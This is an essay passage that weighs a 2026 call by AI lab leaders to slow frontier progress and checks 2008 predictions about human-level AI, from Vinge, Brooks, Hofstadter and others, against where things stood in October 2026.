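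In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He had read a draft of Altman's 2015 post and helped write the 2016 list of safety problems. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, which is the first stage of what Good described in 1965. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised to match that commitment.

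Little in the proposal was new. Altman had wanted outside reviews in 2015, and one of the Asilomar principles was that developers should not race. But the people proposing a slowdown now run the laboratories, so they have the power to carry it out and also a reason to prefer one that they manage themselves.

### The forecasts of 2008, checked in October 2026

Some of the claims in the IEEE Spectrum issue had dates or tests attached, though few of them are settled.

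| Claim in 2008 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vinge: he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence had not arrived by 2030 | Still running |
| Brooks: human-like AI probably won't arrive before 2030 | Still running |
| Brooks's first ability: a two-year-old's object recognition | Disputed; very good in photographs, less certain in an unfamiliar, cluttered room |
| His second: a four-year-old's language | Met, on most readings |
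| His third: a six-year-old's dexterity | Not met, according to Brooks |
| His fourth: an eight-year-old's social understanding | Disputed |
| Hofstadter: probably not in the next couple of centuries | Still running, but he has abandoned it |
| Horgan: supercomputers will pass 10 quadrillion operations a second within a decade | Settled; one did in 2011 |

Vinge had given two deadlines, 2023 and 2030. His 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, forecast the "technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and the end of the human era shortly after. Whether the means existed by 2023 is debatable, but the human era had not ended. In notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the 2030 deadline and set the standard at creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". The AI of 2026 is better than most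 people at some kinds of intellectual work but falls far short of that standard.

Vinge and Brooks could both turn out to be right, because they were talking about different kinds of machines. Brooks meant machines with "cognition and consciousness recognizably similar to our own", while Vinge meant only machines more capable than people. A program that was better than everyone at science and strategy in 2029, but had no hands and no inner life, would fit Vinge's prediction without contradicting Brooks's.

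Progress on Brooks's four abilities has been uneven. He concedes that ChatGPT and its rivals go "way past the old comparisons" associated with the Turing test, though he complains that they lack lasting memory. He writes that robot hands in wide use have hardly improved in forty years, although suction grippers have, and he expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" beside human hands beyond 2036. He knows of no robot that can walk into a strange house and open doors with unfamiliar kinds of handles, as a four-year-old can. Brooks sells warehouse robots and has an interest in casting doubt on rival designs, but he has also put tens of millions of cleaning robots into homes.

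The social ability is the hardest to judge. In a 2024 study in Nature Human Behaviour, GPT-4 matched or beat people at working out false beliefs and indirect requests from short written stories, but did worse at spotting tactless remarks. Brooks means a more demanding ability than written tests measure. Brooks (2026) tidied up his list of predictions in July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He still doesn't expect a robot to have a six-year-old's understanding of the existence of humans before 2050, or to seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

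In 2008 Koch and Tononi, as abridged by Andy Ross, proposed concise picture description as another test of consciousness. Programs now routinely write such descriptions. But Koch has since argued that an ordinary digital computer cannot be conscious, whatever program it runs, because of how its parts are connected. By his theory, a good description would not show that the computer was conscious.

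Horgan's figure of 10 quadrillion operations a second was a rough estimate of the brain's speed. Japan's K computer passed it three years later, and nothing like a mind appeared, which supports Lanier and Chalmers's view that software was the harder part. Hofstadter's forecast could not be proved right until about 2208, but he gave up on it within fifteen years.
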